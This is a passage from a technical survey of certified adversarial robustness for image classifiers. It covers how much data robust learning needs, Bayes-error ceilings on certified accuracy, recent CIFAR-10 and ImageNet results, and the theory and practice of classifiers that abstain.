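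The slow growth may reflect how far a new image typically lies from the nearest training image. If images vary in about d* independent ways, this distance shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d*), where n is the number of training images. Prach and Lampert estimated d* at about 28 for CIFAR-10, so doubling the data shortens the distance by only about 2.4%, and halving the distance takes 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as much data. They calculated that a typical new image would lie within a distance of about 1 of a training image only if there were at least 10³¹ training images. They did not prove that certified accuracy depends on this distance.

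### A robust classifier that is nearly impossible to learn

Prach and Lampert prove that the gap between fitting and learning can be very large. For any training set size n, they construct a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51% on average over the family.

Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. The first d − 1 are each 1 or −1 at random, so together they specify a corner of a hypercube. A rule φ labels every corner 1 or −1. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

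A classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate is always right. A robust classifier can instead round each of the first d − 1 coordinates to 1 or −1 and look up φ for that corner, which makes it right under every perturbation smaller than 1.

Learning the robust classifier is hard because an attacker can set the last coordinate to zero with a perturbation of size δ, so the classifier must learn φ. If φ is drawn at random from all possible rules, the labels of the corners in the training set give no information about the labels of the other corners, and the classifier can do no better than guess those. For n = 50,000, d is 23 and the hypercube has about 4.2 million corners. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

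The training points are easy to fit robustly. Two inputs with different labels are at different corners and therefore more than 2 apart, so a nearest-neighbour rule gives every training point a certified radius of 1. A classifier can therefore have perfect certified accuracy on the training set and still do no better than guessing on new data.

Prach and Lampert also prove that an amount of data exponential in the number of coordinates, d, is always enough for robust classification if each coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust within an ℓ∞ distance δ. With 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d training points, a nearest-neighbour rule reaches an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius δ/2. The proof divides the input space into boxes of width at most δ and shows that a new input almost always shares its box with a training point. For CIFAR-10-sized images and δ = 0.106, half the separation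 of the training images, the formula gives more than 10^3073 images.

The hypercube result averages over every possible labelling, most of which have no pattern. Real labels do have patterns, so the theorem doesn't predict how much data a real task needs. The gap between the data needed for accuracy and for robustness is much smaller in an earlier example by Schmidt and colleagues, which Prach and Lampert discuss. In that example, one training point is enough to learn an accurate classifier of two bell-shaped classes, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

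### Faint features in real images

Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10 resembles the hypercube by splitting its images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the 3,072 components, turned the result back into images, and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on them, this time with augmentation. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.14.

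| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary test accuracy | Certified, training | Certified, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 resemble the last coordinate of the hypercube. They hold only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can correctly label 85% of new images from them. Even with just the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, an ordinary network reached 39% accuracy. A certified network cannot use any of these components, because small perturbations can overwrite such faint signals.

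The first 16 components resemble the corners. A 1-Lipschitz network trained on these components alone, without augmentation, reached 97% certified accuracy on the training images, but the components are of little use for classifying new images. Combining them with the faint components gave 86% ordinary accuracy but only 35% certified accuracy.

CIFAR-10 is still much easier than the hypercube. The first 512 components give almost the same certified test accuracy as the full images, so components 17 to 512 must contain signals that are both strong enough to certify and useful on new images.

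### Data needs when the classes are well separated

The amount of data a robust classifier needs also depends on how far the separation between classes exceeds what the radius requires. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) studied two classes that a linear boundary can separate while staying at least r away from both. They proved that for any learning method trained on n points in d dimensions, some such distribution gives an expected robust error of at least order d/n. On the same distributions, a maximum-margin classifier, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the training points, has an ordinary error of at most order 1/n, so robustness can require about d times as much data.

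A boundary with no room to spare is hard to learn because it needs exactly the right position and angle, which can be determined only from training points close to the gap. If the classes leave an extra distance γ on each side, an algorithm by Bhattacharjee and colleagues has a robust error of at most the order of Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the largest distance between two inputs. This bound does not depend on d. A radius well below half the separation therefore makes learning easier, just as it allows higher confidence at the edges of the safe regions. The results cover linear classifiers and, in part, kernel methods, which are linear after a transformation of the inputs.

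### When the classes themselves overlap

So far, each input has had one correct label. If the same input can belong to either of two classes, some errors will remain no matter how much data is available. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on new data. It equals the average of 1 − max_k p(k | x) over inputs x, where p(k | x) is the probability that x belongs to class k. It can be positive even when no two training points conflict, as in the earlier example of two overlapping distributions in 100 dimensions.

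Zhang and Sun (2024) use this idea in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* to estimate a ceiling on certified accuracy. They first estimate how densely each class fills the input space, usually by kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every sample and sums the bumps. They then blur each class's density by averaging it over a region the size of the safe region, since robustness extends each input's label to its neighbours. Blurring can increase the overlap between classes but never reduce it. Finally, they find the boundary between the blurred classes. Inputs too close to the boundary count as errors, and each input further away contributes the probability that its label isn't the most likely one. The ceiling is 1 minus the total error.

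The table compares these ceilings with the certified accuracy of networks that Zhang and Sun trained using SABR. Moons and Chan are artificial two-dimensional data sets with two classes.

| Data set | ℓ∞ radius | Bayes error before blurring | Estimated ceiling | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 8.5% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Chan | 0.15 | 5.4% | 34.2% | 32.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 3.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
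| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.2% | 67.5% | 60.1% |

The best published CIFAR-10 result that Zhang and Sun cite is 62.8%, from 2023. *CTBENCH* later reported 64.4%, which is also below the ceiling. A stricter calculation, which also requires every real input in the safe region to get its own correct label, lowers the CIFAR-10 ceiling to 63.2%.

The CIFAR-10 figure is an estimate, not a proven limit. A Bayes error of 5.2% would mean that no classifier can exceed 94.8% accuracy, but Zhang and Sun report 97.9% for their ordinary network. Kernel density estimation also adds some blur, which can make separate classes appear to overlap.

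The formula can give too low a ceiling even when the densities are known exactly. Suppose one class lies at 0 on a line, the other lies at 2.5, and r = 1. With a boundary at 1.25, every input is certified at radius 1, so certified accuracy is 100%. Blurring spreads the classes over the ranges from −1 to 1 and from 1.5 to 3.5. The formula counts a blurred input as an error if it lies within 1 of the other class's range. A quarter of the blurred inputs are that close, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%.

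In response to the objection that real image classes are well separated, Zhang and Sun argue that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty about the label is inevitable. They cite a project in which people relabelling CIFAR-10 images disagreed on over a third of them. This is good evidence that some images are ambiguous, but one dissenting annotator doesn't make an image's class highly uncertain, so the share of disputed images is a poor guide to the size of the Bayes error. The ceiling also applies only to new data, since the CIFAR-10 training images are far enough apart for a perfect robust fit at 2/255.

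### Certified accuracy in 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the strongest results among Lipschitz-based methods. Its networks use orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and so have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Earlier methods recomputed such matrices from unconstrained parameters at each step, which was slow. LipNeXt updates them directly, keeping them orthogonal up to small errors that it corrects after each epoch. It also replaces convolutions with shifts of some features by one position. These changes let the researchers train networks with up to two billion parameters.

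The best CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and also learned from images generated by a diffusion model. It reached 92.7% clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed test images) and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. The generated images helped most at larger radii. For a network half that size, they raised certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 0.14 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 0.42. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so whether its certificates are valid depends on rounding throughout the system.

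Randomized smoothing gives much higher figures on ImageNet. The leading approach uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy of an image, then classifies the cleaned copy. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that errors in noise removal shift the images away from what the classifier expects. They therefore trained the classifier on noise chosen to make these errors as harmful as possible. They certified only 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. With 100 images, a figure of 64% on ImageNet is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

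A single noise level cannot work well at both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested an existing CIFAR-10 classifier at several noise levels σ. With σ = 0.25, it had 86.6% clean accuracy and 57.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, but could not certify any image at radius 1. With σ = 1, it had 19.3% certified accuracy at radius 1, but clean accuracy fell to 48.0%. The paper's method uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. The certificate then holds within the smaller of two radii, one for the choice of noise level and one for the label.

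The table gives clean and certified accuracy on test images, with all radii in ℓ2.

| Data set | Radius | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 46.6% |
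| ImageNet | 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 | Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 64% |

The two ImageNet results for LipNeXt come from separate networks, each trained for a different radius. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents a newer smoothing method that beats the methods it was compared with but falls short of the results of Hedayatnia and colleagues. It reaches 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75, compared with their 54.6%, and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5, compared with their 56%.

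In an October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues put the best uncertified CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack at 74%, achieved by a network trained on 300 million generated images. According to a forecast they cite, reaching the expected plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as that network used. These accuracies are for ℓ∞ perturbations, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

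Test figures like these are a poor guide to how well a network fits its training points. In the principal-component experiments, the network trained on full images had 93% certified accuracy on the training set and 62% on the test set. LipNeXt shows a similar pattern when trained without generated images. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean test accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small data set.

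Limited capacity may still be part of the problem on ImageNet. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling LipNeXt's width raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. It remains open whether a trained network can certify nearly every ImageNet training image at radius 1, as the MLP did for CIFAR-10.

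## Why a reject option is argued to be needed

When D exceeds 2r, a classifier can have a certified radius of r at every training point and still assign a class to every possible input. Arguments for a reject output (⊥) therefore rest on a further requirement, either that the system also handle inputs outside the training set or that it have a certified radius larger than D/2.

### Inputs near a decision boundary

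Suppose a classifier names a class for every input, and labels one input "cat" and another "dog". The midpoint between them must have a different label from at least one of them, so one half of the line also has differently labelled ends. Repeating this step halves the distance each time. If the original inputs are a distance of 1 apart, ten steps give two inputs with different labels less than 0.001 apart. Therefore, no fixed robustness radius above zero can hold at every input.

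The argument assumes that the classifier uses at least two labels, that it must answer everywhere, and that the input space is connected, meaning it has no gaps. Stored images have gaps between them because pixel values come in steps of 1/255. A radius below 1/255 therefore holds at every image, since no other image lies that close. But changing one pixel at a time by 1/255 can turn an image with one label into an image with another, and the label must change at one of those steps. Every radius of 1/255 or more therefore fails at some image.

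Global robustness, as Leino and colleagues define it, allows a model to reject some inputs instead of classifying them. Inputs that the model assigns to different classes must be more than ε apart, with a band of rejected inputs between them.

Any ordinary classifier becomes globally robust if it returns its label only where it has a certified radius of ε/2 and rejects the input (⊥) elsewhere. If two inputs at most ε apart both receive a class label, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each. Both certificates therefore apply to the midpoint, so the two labels must be the same. Leino and colleagues build this check into the network as an extra score.

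A classifier that returns ⊥ everywhere also satisfies the definition, so global robustness is useful only together with accuracy. In a globally robust classifier, no perturbation of size ε or less can turn one class into another, but there are still boundaries between accepted and rejected inputs. The halving argument also applies to a line from "cat" to ⊥, so some accepted inputs lie arbitrarily close to rejected ones.

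The boundary argument supports a reject option for systems that must guarantee a radius with every answer. If a system built on the best LipNeXt network had to guarantee an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, it would withhold a correct answer on 11% of CIFAR-10 test images. The argument does not show that the training points need rejection, because the decision boundary can run between their safe regions when D exceeds 2r.

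### Up to twice the radius on the same data

A reject option can also help at the training points when r is too large for the ordinary requirement. Suppose the classifier must label every training point correctly, but may return either that point's label or ⊥ elsewhere within distance r of it. Two training points u and v with different labels then conflict only if they are at most r apart, because v must receive its own label as a training point but only u's label or ⊥ as a perturbed version of u.

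If D exceeds r, a classifier can avoid conflict by naming the right class at each training point and returning ⊥ everywhere else. The condition D > 2r therefore weakens to D > r, which doubles the range of possible radii.

That classifier would reject almost every new input, but a less extreme one exists. Suppose the label must also stay the same within some smaller distance s of each training point. The ball of radius s around u must then not touch the ball of radius r around v, which requires

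D > r + s.

When this condition holds, a classifier can give each training point's label to all inputs within s of it and return ⊥ elsewhere. Setting s = r recovers the ordinary condition, and setting s = 0 gives D > r. Once r exceeds D/2, any further increase in r, the distance free of wrong labels, reduces s, the distance over which the answer is guaranteed to stay the same, by an equal amount.

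For example, suppose a cat is at 0 and a dog is at 1 on a line, so D = 1, and let r = 0.7. The safe regions overlap between 0.3 and 0.7, so no classifier that always answers can be right throughout both. With a reject option, it can answer "cat" below 0.3, "dog" above 0.7 and ⊥ in between. An attacker who starts at the cat can reach 0.7 but not the inputs labelled "dog", and the same holds in reverse. At r = 1 the attacker can move the cat all the way to the dog, so rejection no longer helps.

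The classifier can still be highly confident at both training points. Let the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" be 10·(0.5 − x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 10. The confidence is then 0.993 at both points, and the classifier rejects inputs where its confidence is 0.881 or less. In the cat's region, the worst-case confidence in the true label is only 0.119, at x = 0.7, where "dog" has the higher score. The classifier avoids a wrong answer there by abstaining.

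But the rejected band also reduces the certified radius from almost 0.5 to almost 0.3. Without the band, a boundary at 0.5 keeps each label fixed for any movement smaller than 0.5. With it, the label is fixed only for movements smaller than 0.3, and an attacker can make the classifier abstain with movements from 0.3 to 0.7.

Apart from a few faulty images, the image sets that Yang and colleagues measured already allow the usual ℓ∞ radii without rejection. Rejection does not help with duplicate images with different labels, because the classifier must still answer at the training point.

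### Rejecting at ε and classifying at ε/2

Tramèr showed that the factor of two also applies to error rates on new data. Suppose a classifier with a reject option, which Tramèr calls a detector, fails the same weakened requirement at distance ε on a share β of inputs. One can then construct a classifier that never abstains and has an error rate of at most β at distance ε/2.

The new classifier runs the detector on its input and returns the label if there is one. If the detector returns ⊥, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input. If the search finds nothing, the classifier guesses a label.

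Suppose the detector is robust at a clean input x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2. The search will then find an input the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the perturbed input. The search may find a different input, but that input is also within ε/2 of the perturbed one, and so within ε of x. The detector never gives a wrong label within ε of x, so the label is correct.

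The idea comes from error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because that isn't enough to turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message. In general, a code can correct about half as many errors as it can detect.

Tramèr also proved the converse, by building a detector from a classifier that never abstains. The detector returns ⊥ if some input within ε/2 would get a different label, and otherwise returns the classifier's label. If the classifier is robust at x to distance ε/2, the detector answers correctly at x. It also never gives a wrong label to an input within ε of x. If it did, the classifier would give the same wrong label to the point halfway between that input and x, which is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would not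 be robust at x.

Tramèr states this converse for any distance measure, but the proof requires a point halfway between two inputs. Without one, the converse can fail. If the only inputs are 0 and 1, a classifier that gives them different labels is robust at distance 1/2, because neither has a neighbour that close. The detector built from this classifier never rejects anything, so an attacker who can move a distance of 1 always succeeds. Under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances on ordinary input space, halfway points always exist and the proof works.

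Turning a detector into a classifier keeps at least the same clean accuracy. Turning a classifier into a detector gives a clean accuracy equal only to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2, because the detector rejects every clean input that is too close to a boundary. A certified classifier makes this second construction practical by replacing the search with a certificate. The resulting detector may reject more inputs than necessary, since a proof can fail at a robust input.

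The hypercube problems of Prach and Lampert illustrate the factor of two. In these problems, a faint last coordinate equal to δ or −δ reveals the label, and the other coordinates are of almost no use to a learner. A detector can reject every input whose last coordinate is not exactly δ or −δ. It is always right for perturbations smaller than 2δ, whereas a classifier that must answer fails at δ. At 2δ, the attacker can replace one valid signal with the other. By Tramèr's construction, no learning method with a reject option can then have a higher average accuracy than the best method without one has at δ, and that accuracy is below 51%.

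More generally, a limit that applies to every possible classifier at distance ε also applies to detectors at distance 2ε. Tramèr's paper gives the second distance as ε/2, but the construction yields 2ε. Limits on what an efficient algorithm can learn do not carry over, because the constructed classifier is inefficient. For a deep network, finding an accepted input within ε/2 is a non-convex optimisation problem that nobody can solve reliably in general.

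Because of this inefficiency, the equivalence does not turn a robust detector into a usable robust classifier, so a reject option might still be the only practical way to get protection. The existence of a robust classifier is also unsurprising, since people already recognise slightly perturbed images. Tramèr draws a stronger conclusion because the construction needs no additional training data. Robustness on new images seemed to depend more on data than on computation, as adversarial training already reached 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. An inefficient classifier with far better robustness would therefore be almost as surprising as an efficient one. This inference rests on experience with existing methods, and computation is known to be the obstacle in some artificial problems.

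Tramèr used the equivalence to check the claims of 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The claim for one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier then known had 30% at that distance. Another detector was claimed to be robust on MNIST at a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of another digit. Rejection cannot help at that distance, for the same reason as in the example with r = 1. Most of these evaluations used fixed attacks, not attacks designed against the detector, and later work broke many of the detectors.

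For certified defences, the equivalence is weaker evidence, because unlimited computation could obviously help by exhaustively checking a whole ball of inputs. Still, the published results matched it closely: certified detectors, which can reject inputs, reached about the same accuracy as certified classifiers at twice the radius. On CIFAR-10, a classifier reached 39% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, and a detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both radii doubled, accuracy fell to 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector.

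### An attacker who can move features any distance

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, argue for rejection using a different model of the attacker. An input's features are the numbers in the network's final layer, just before it chooses a class. In an ordinary network, a tiny change to the image can move these features a long way. They idealise this by letting the attacker move the features any distance, but only along directions in a randomly chosen subspace. The attacker knows the classifier and the available directions before choosing where to move the features, and the true label stays the same.

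Under these assumptions, a classifier that must always answer is vulnerable however far apart the classes are. For any division of the feature space into two or more classes, any data distribution and any δ > 0, there is at least one class where, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of its examples, a random direction leads to a different label with probability at least 1/2 − δ.

The proof uses a ball in feature space so large that the data lie close to its centre. At least one class fills no more than half of the ball. An attacker who can move any distance starts from an example of that class and moves towards a random point in the ball. That point has a different label with a probability of about one half or more. Bending the decision boundary to protect one class only leaves less space for the other.

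The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. If the attacker could change only one coordinate at a time, rejection would not always be necessary. For example, Balcan and colleagues place one class at (1, 1, 1) and another at (−1, −1, −1). A classifier that follows the majority of the signs still classifies both points correctly after any change to a single coordinate, however large.

The assumption that an attacker can move features an unlimited distance matters even more for certified defences. If the features have a Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size r moves them by at most L·r, so the theorem does not apply to a network that bounds L. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that real networks limit the movement and that the reachable features would not form an exact subspace. They are considering a trained network whose features an attacker can still push across the boundary. The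 assumption also suits some cases outside image recognition. For example, a company could improve its score in a rating of employers by changing job titles, which would let it set its ratio of managers to other staff to almost any value.

Their defence is a nearest-neighbour rule with a threshold. It returns the label of the nearest training example in feature space if that example is closer than a distance a, and abstains otherwise. Let b be the distance from a test input's features to the nearest training example of another class, n the number of feature dimensions and m the number of training examples. When a is small compared with b and the attacker has one random line to move along, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

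m·(a/b)^(n−1).

The attacker succeeds only if the line passes within distance a of a differently labelled training example. These directions form a narrow cone around each such example, and in many dimensions a narrow cone contains a tiny share of all directions. With 50,000 examples, 512 dimensions and a equal to half of b, the bound is below 10⁻¹⁴⁸. With 10 dimensions it is above 1, so it provides no guarantee. If the attacker controls a k-dimensional subspace, the bound has a similar form with n − k in the exponent, so the guarantee weakens as k approaches n.

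The rule must also answer most ordinary inputs. Balcan and colleagues assume that a small number of balls of radius a/2 cover nearly all of each class, and that each ball is likely enough to contain a training example. If a ball contains one, any new input in that ball is within distance a of it. With high probability, the rule abstains on no more than the small share of inputs outside the balls.

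Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10, using 512 features from a network they had trained to place images of the same class close together. The table shows results against an attacker who can move an example's features only along one random line. For the last two rows, they first deleted training examples that were closer than the threshold distance to another class. The error columns do not count abstentions as errors.

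| Classifier | Error on clean images | Error under attack | Abstains on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, always answers | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Threshold 3 | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Threshold 2 | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| Threshold 3, with deletion | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Threshold 2, with deletion | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Protection in this model comes from rejecting inputs far from the training data, whereas Leino and colleagues place a rejection band between classes. Rejecting inputs near the boundary would not have protected the linear classifier, because an attacker who can move an input any distance can move it past the band to a region where the classifier is confident again. The low error under attack also holds only for random lines in feature space, and it does not give a certified radius for changes to the pixels.

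### Test inputs with no link to the training data

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the distance limit and lets an attacker choose any test inputs. Some rejection is then unavoidable. If all the training data sit at one point, for example, they give no information about the correct label anywhere else.

A reject rule fixed in advance is not enough either. If the classifier accepts and mislabels even one input, an attacker can fill the test set with copies of it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding what to reject. Suppose the positive inputs form an interval on a line and every training example is negative. The interval must lie within a single gap between training examples, but the learner doesn't know which one. If it rejects the test inputs in every gap that holds more than k of them and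 labels the rest negative, it makes at most k errors.

Their general algorithm, Rejectron, first fits a classifier h to the training data. It then searches for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees on many test inputs, and rejects the inputs on which the two disagree. It repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small share of the remaining test inputs. The method assumes that some classifier of this type is always right. If h were still wrong on many of the remaining inputs, that classifier would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

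With n training examples and n test inputs, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs on which the final classifier gives a wrong answer is at most 2ε*, and it rejects at most a share ε* of inputs from the training distribution, where

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

This version of the guarantee assumes the test inputs are independent draws from some distribution, which may be completely different from the training distribution. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of the chosen type can label in every possible way. For d = 10, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee limits errors to about 6.8% and rejections to about 3.4%. A related guarantee covers an attacker who sees h and then alters the test inputs at will.

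The rejection limit applies only to inputs like the training data. If the test inputs are entirely different, the algorithm may reject all of them, and no method could guarantee otherwise. The guarantee also needs more data than ordinary learning. Achieving a combined rate of errors and rejections of ε requires a number of examples proportional to d/ε², compared with roughly d/ε when the test inputs come from the training distribution.

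Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simpler version on handwritten letters. They found one misclassified image for each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each image, slightly changing one pixel in every copy. An existing method whose rejection rule was set without using the test inputs failed on the copies, although it worked well on a test set in which half the letters were capitals. A model trained to distinguish training inputs from test inputs rejected mostly the copies and few ordinary letters.

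Rejectron accepts every training example because the classifiers it compares all assign the same labels to those examples. Its guarantee therefore supports the need for a reject option only away from the training points, and does not provide a certified radius around them.

### The trade-off that remains

A classifier with a reject option still faces a trade-off between performance on clean inputs and robustness. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) studied two classes with known distributions and a fixed decision boundary. They defined nominal error as the share of clean inputs that the classifier mislabels or rejects, and adversarial error as the share of perturbed inputs that it accepts and mislabels. They proved that enlarging the rejected region raises nominal error and lowers adversarial error, wherever the region lies.

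The proof compares two groups of inputs in the added region, where the classifier now abstains. Clean inputs that it used to label correctly now count as nominal errors, while perturbed inputs that it used to mislabel no longer count as adversarial errors. The decline in nominal performance therefore comes entirely from extra abstentions, not from more mislabeled clean inputs.

One example has two equally common classes on a line, with exponential distributions of rates 1.5 and 0.5. An attacker changes the rates to 1.2 and 0.7. With a boundary at 1.10, where the two clean densities are equal, nominal error is 30.8% and adversarial error is 40.2%. If the classifier rejects everything between 0.8 and 1.4, nominal error rises to 40.2% and adversarial error falls to 30.8%.

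The location of the rejected region still matters. Rejecting everything above 3.33 raises nominal error by the same amount, to 40.2%, but lowers adversarial error only to 39.3%, because few mislabelled inputs lie that far out. The theorem compares a region with a larger one that contains it, so it does not imply that all regions are equally good. Al Makdah and colleagues also derive conditions that the best region must satisfy for one-dimensional inputs.

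They confirmed the trade-off on MNIST with four networks with Lipschitz constants limited to 5, 10, 20 and 300. Each network abstained when its highest class probability fell below a threshold. For the steepest network (300), raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the rejected share only to about 10%, and raising it from 0.95 to 1 rejected the remaining 90%. For the flattest (5), the rejected share grew almost evenly over the whole range of thresholds. A confidence threshold therefore depends on the scale of the scores, as confidence itself does.

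The theorem assumes a fixed decision boundary, so it does not show whether rejecting inputs is better than moving the boundary. Al Makdah and colleagues note that a classifier that always answers could have the same two error rates as one that abstains. They leave open whether adjusting the boundary and the rejected region together would improve the trade-off.

The theorem also assumes that clean inputs can occur in the added region, which may be false on a finite training set. In the example with a cat at 0, a dog at 1 and r = 0.7, the rejected band between 0.3 and 0.7 contains no training point. Rejecting inputs in this band removes every wrong label within the attacker's reach, while nominal error on the two training points stays at zero. The trade-off appears once new clean inputs fall inside the band.

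## How certified defences abstain

Certified defences abstain for different reasons, although ⊥ is treated as a single kind of output in arguments for rejection. A smoothed classifier abstains when a sample of noisy copies of the input is not enough to determine which class wins the vote. A globally robust network abstains when its margin is too small to certify a chosen radius. A network trained to detect attacks has a separate reject class, and choosing that class for a perturbed input counts as a success.

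### Votes that are too close

The ideal smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest exact vote probability, so it gives an answer everywhere except at ties. A program can only estimate these probabilities from a sample of votes, so *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* gives separate procedures for predicting a class and certifying a radius, both of which can abstain.

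The prediction procedure classifies n noisy copies of the input and takes the two highest vote counts, n_A and n_B. It then computes how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each of the n_A + n_B votes were a fair coin flip. It returns the leading class if that probability is at most α and abstains otherwise.

Suppose that α is 0.001, n is 100 and only two classes receive votes. The probability that 100 fair coin flips split at least as unevenly as 67 to 33 is 0.0009, which is below α, so the procedure returns the leading class at that split. At 66 to 34 the probability is 0.0018, which is above α, so the procedure abstains. With 1,000 copies the leading class needs about 553 votes, and with 10,000 it needs about 5,165, or only 51.7%.

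The procedure returns a class other than the ideal classifier's choice with probability at most α. This error occurs only if a less popular class leads by a wide margin in the sample by chance, and a theorem by Hung and Fithian bounds the probability of that. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so the returned label can still be incorrect.

The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

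| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 cut abstentions by 11 percentage points, but only 4 of those points became correct answers and the other 7 became wrong ones. Most abstentions at 100 copies were therefore on images that the ideal classifier gets wrong. The larger sample also raised the time per image from 0.15 to 15 seconds.

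### Certifying a radius from a sample

The certification procedure uses 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate class, then 100,000 new ones to measure how often the base classifier predicts that class. If it used the same copies for both steps, a class that led by chance would also get an inflated vote share.

The procedure computes a lower bound p on the candidate's true vote probability from the candidate's count. It sets p to the vote probability at which a count this high or higher would occur with probability α, so p exceeds the true probability at most a fraction α of the time. If p is above 1/2, the procedure returns the candidate with the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

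With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, if the candidate gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes, p is 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 that a known probability of 0.9 would give. If the candidate gets 50,300 votes, p is 0.498 and the procedure abstains, although the candidate won a majority of the sample. A million copies with the same vote share would raise p to 0.501, but the radius would be only 0.002. With two classes and a sample this large, an abstention therefore loses almost no certified radius.

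An input can also fail certification when the procedure does not abstain. If the candidate class receives 75,000 votes, the procedure returns that class with a radius of 0.33. The input is still uncertified if the application requires a radius of 0.5, because a radius of 0.5 requires a vote probability above 0.841.

The prediction and certification procedures can disagree when votes spread over many classes. Suppose one class gets half the votes, the runner-up gets a fifth and several others share the rest. The prediction procedure returns the leading class, but the certification procedure almost always abstains because its lower bound on that class's probability falls below 1/2. The original formula, with separate probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, would give a radius of 0.42σ. The certification procedure loses this radius because it counts all votes not guaranteed to the leader as votes for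 one rival. Cohen and colleagues chose this simplification because the runner-up usually receives most of the remaining votes.

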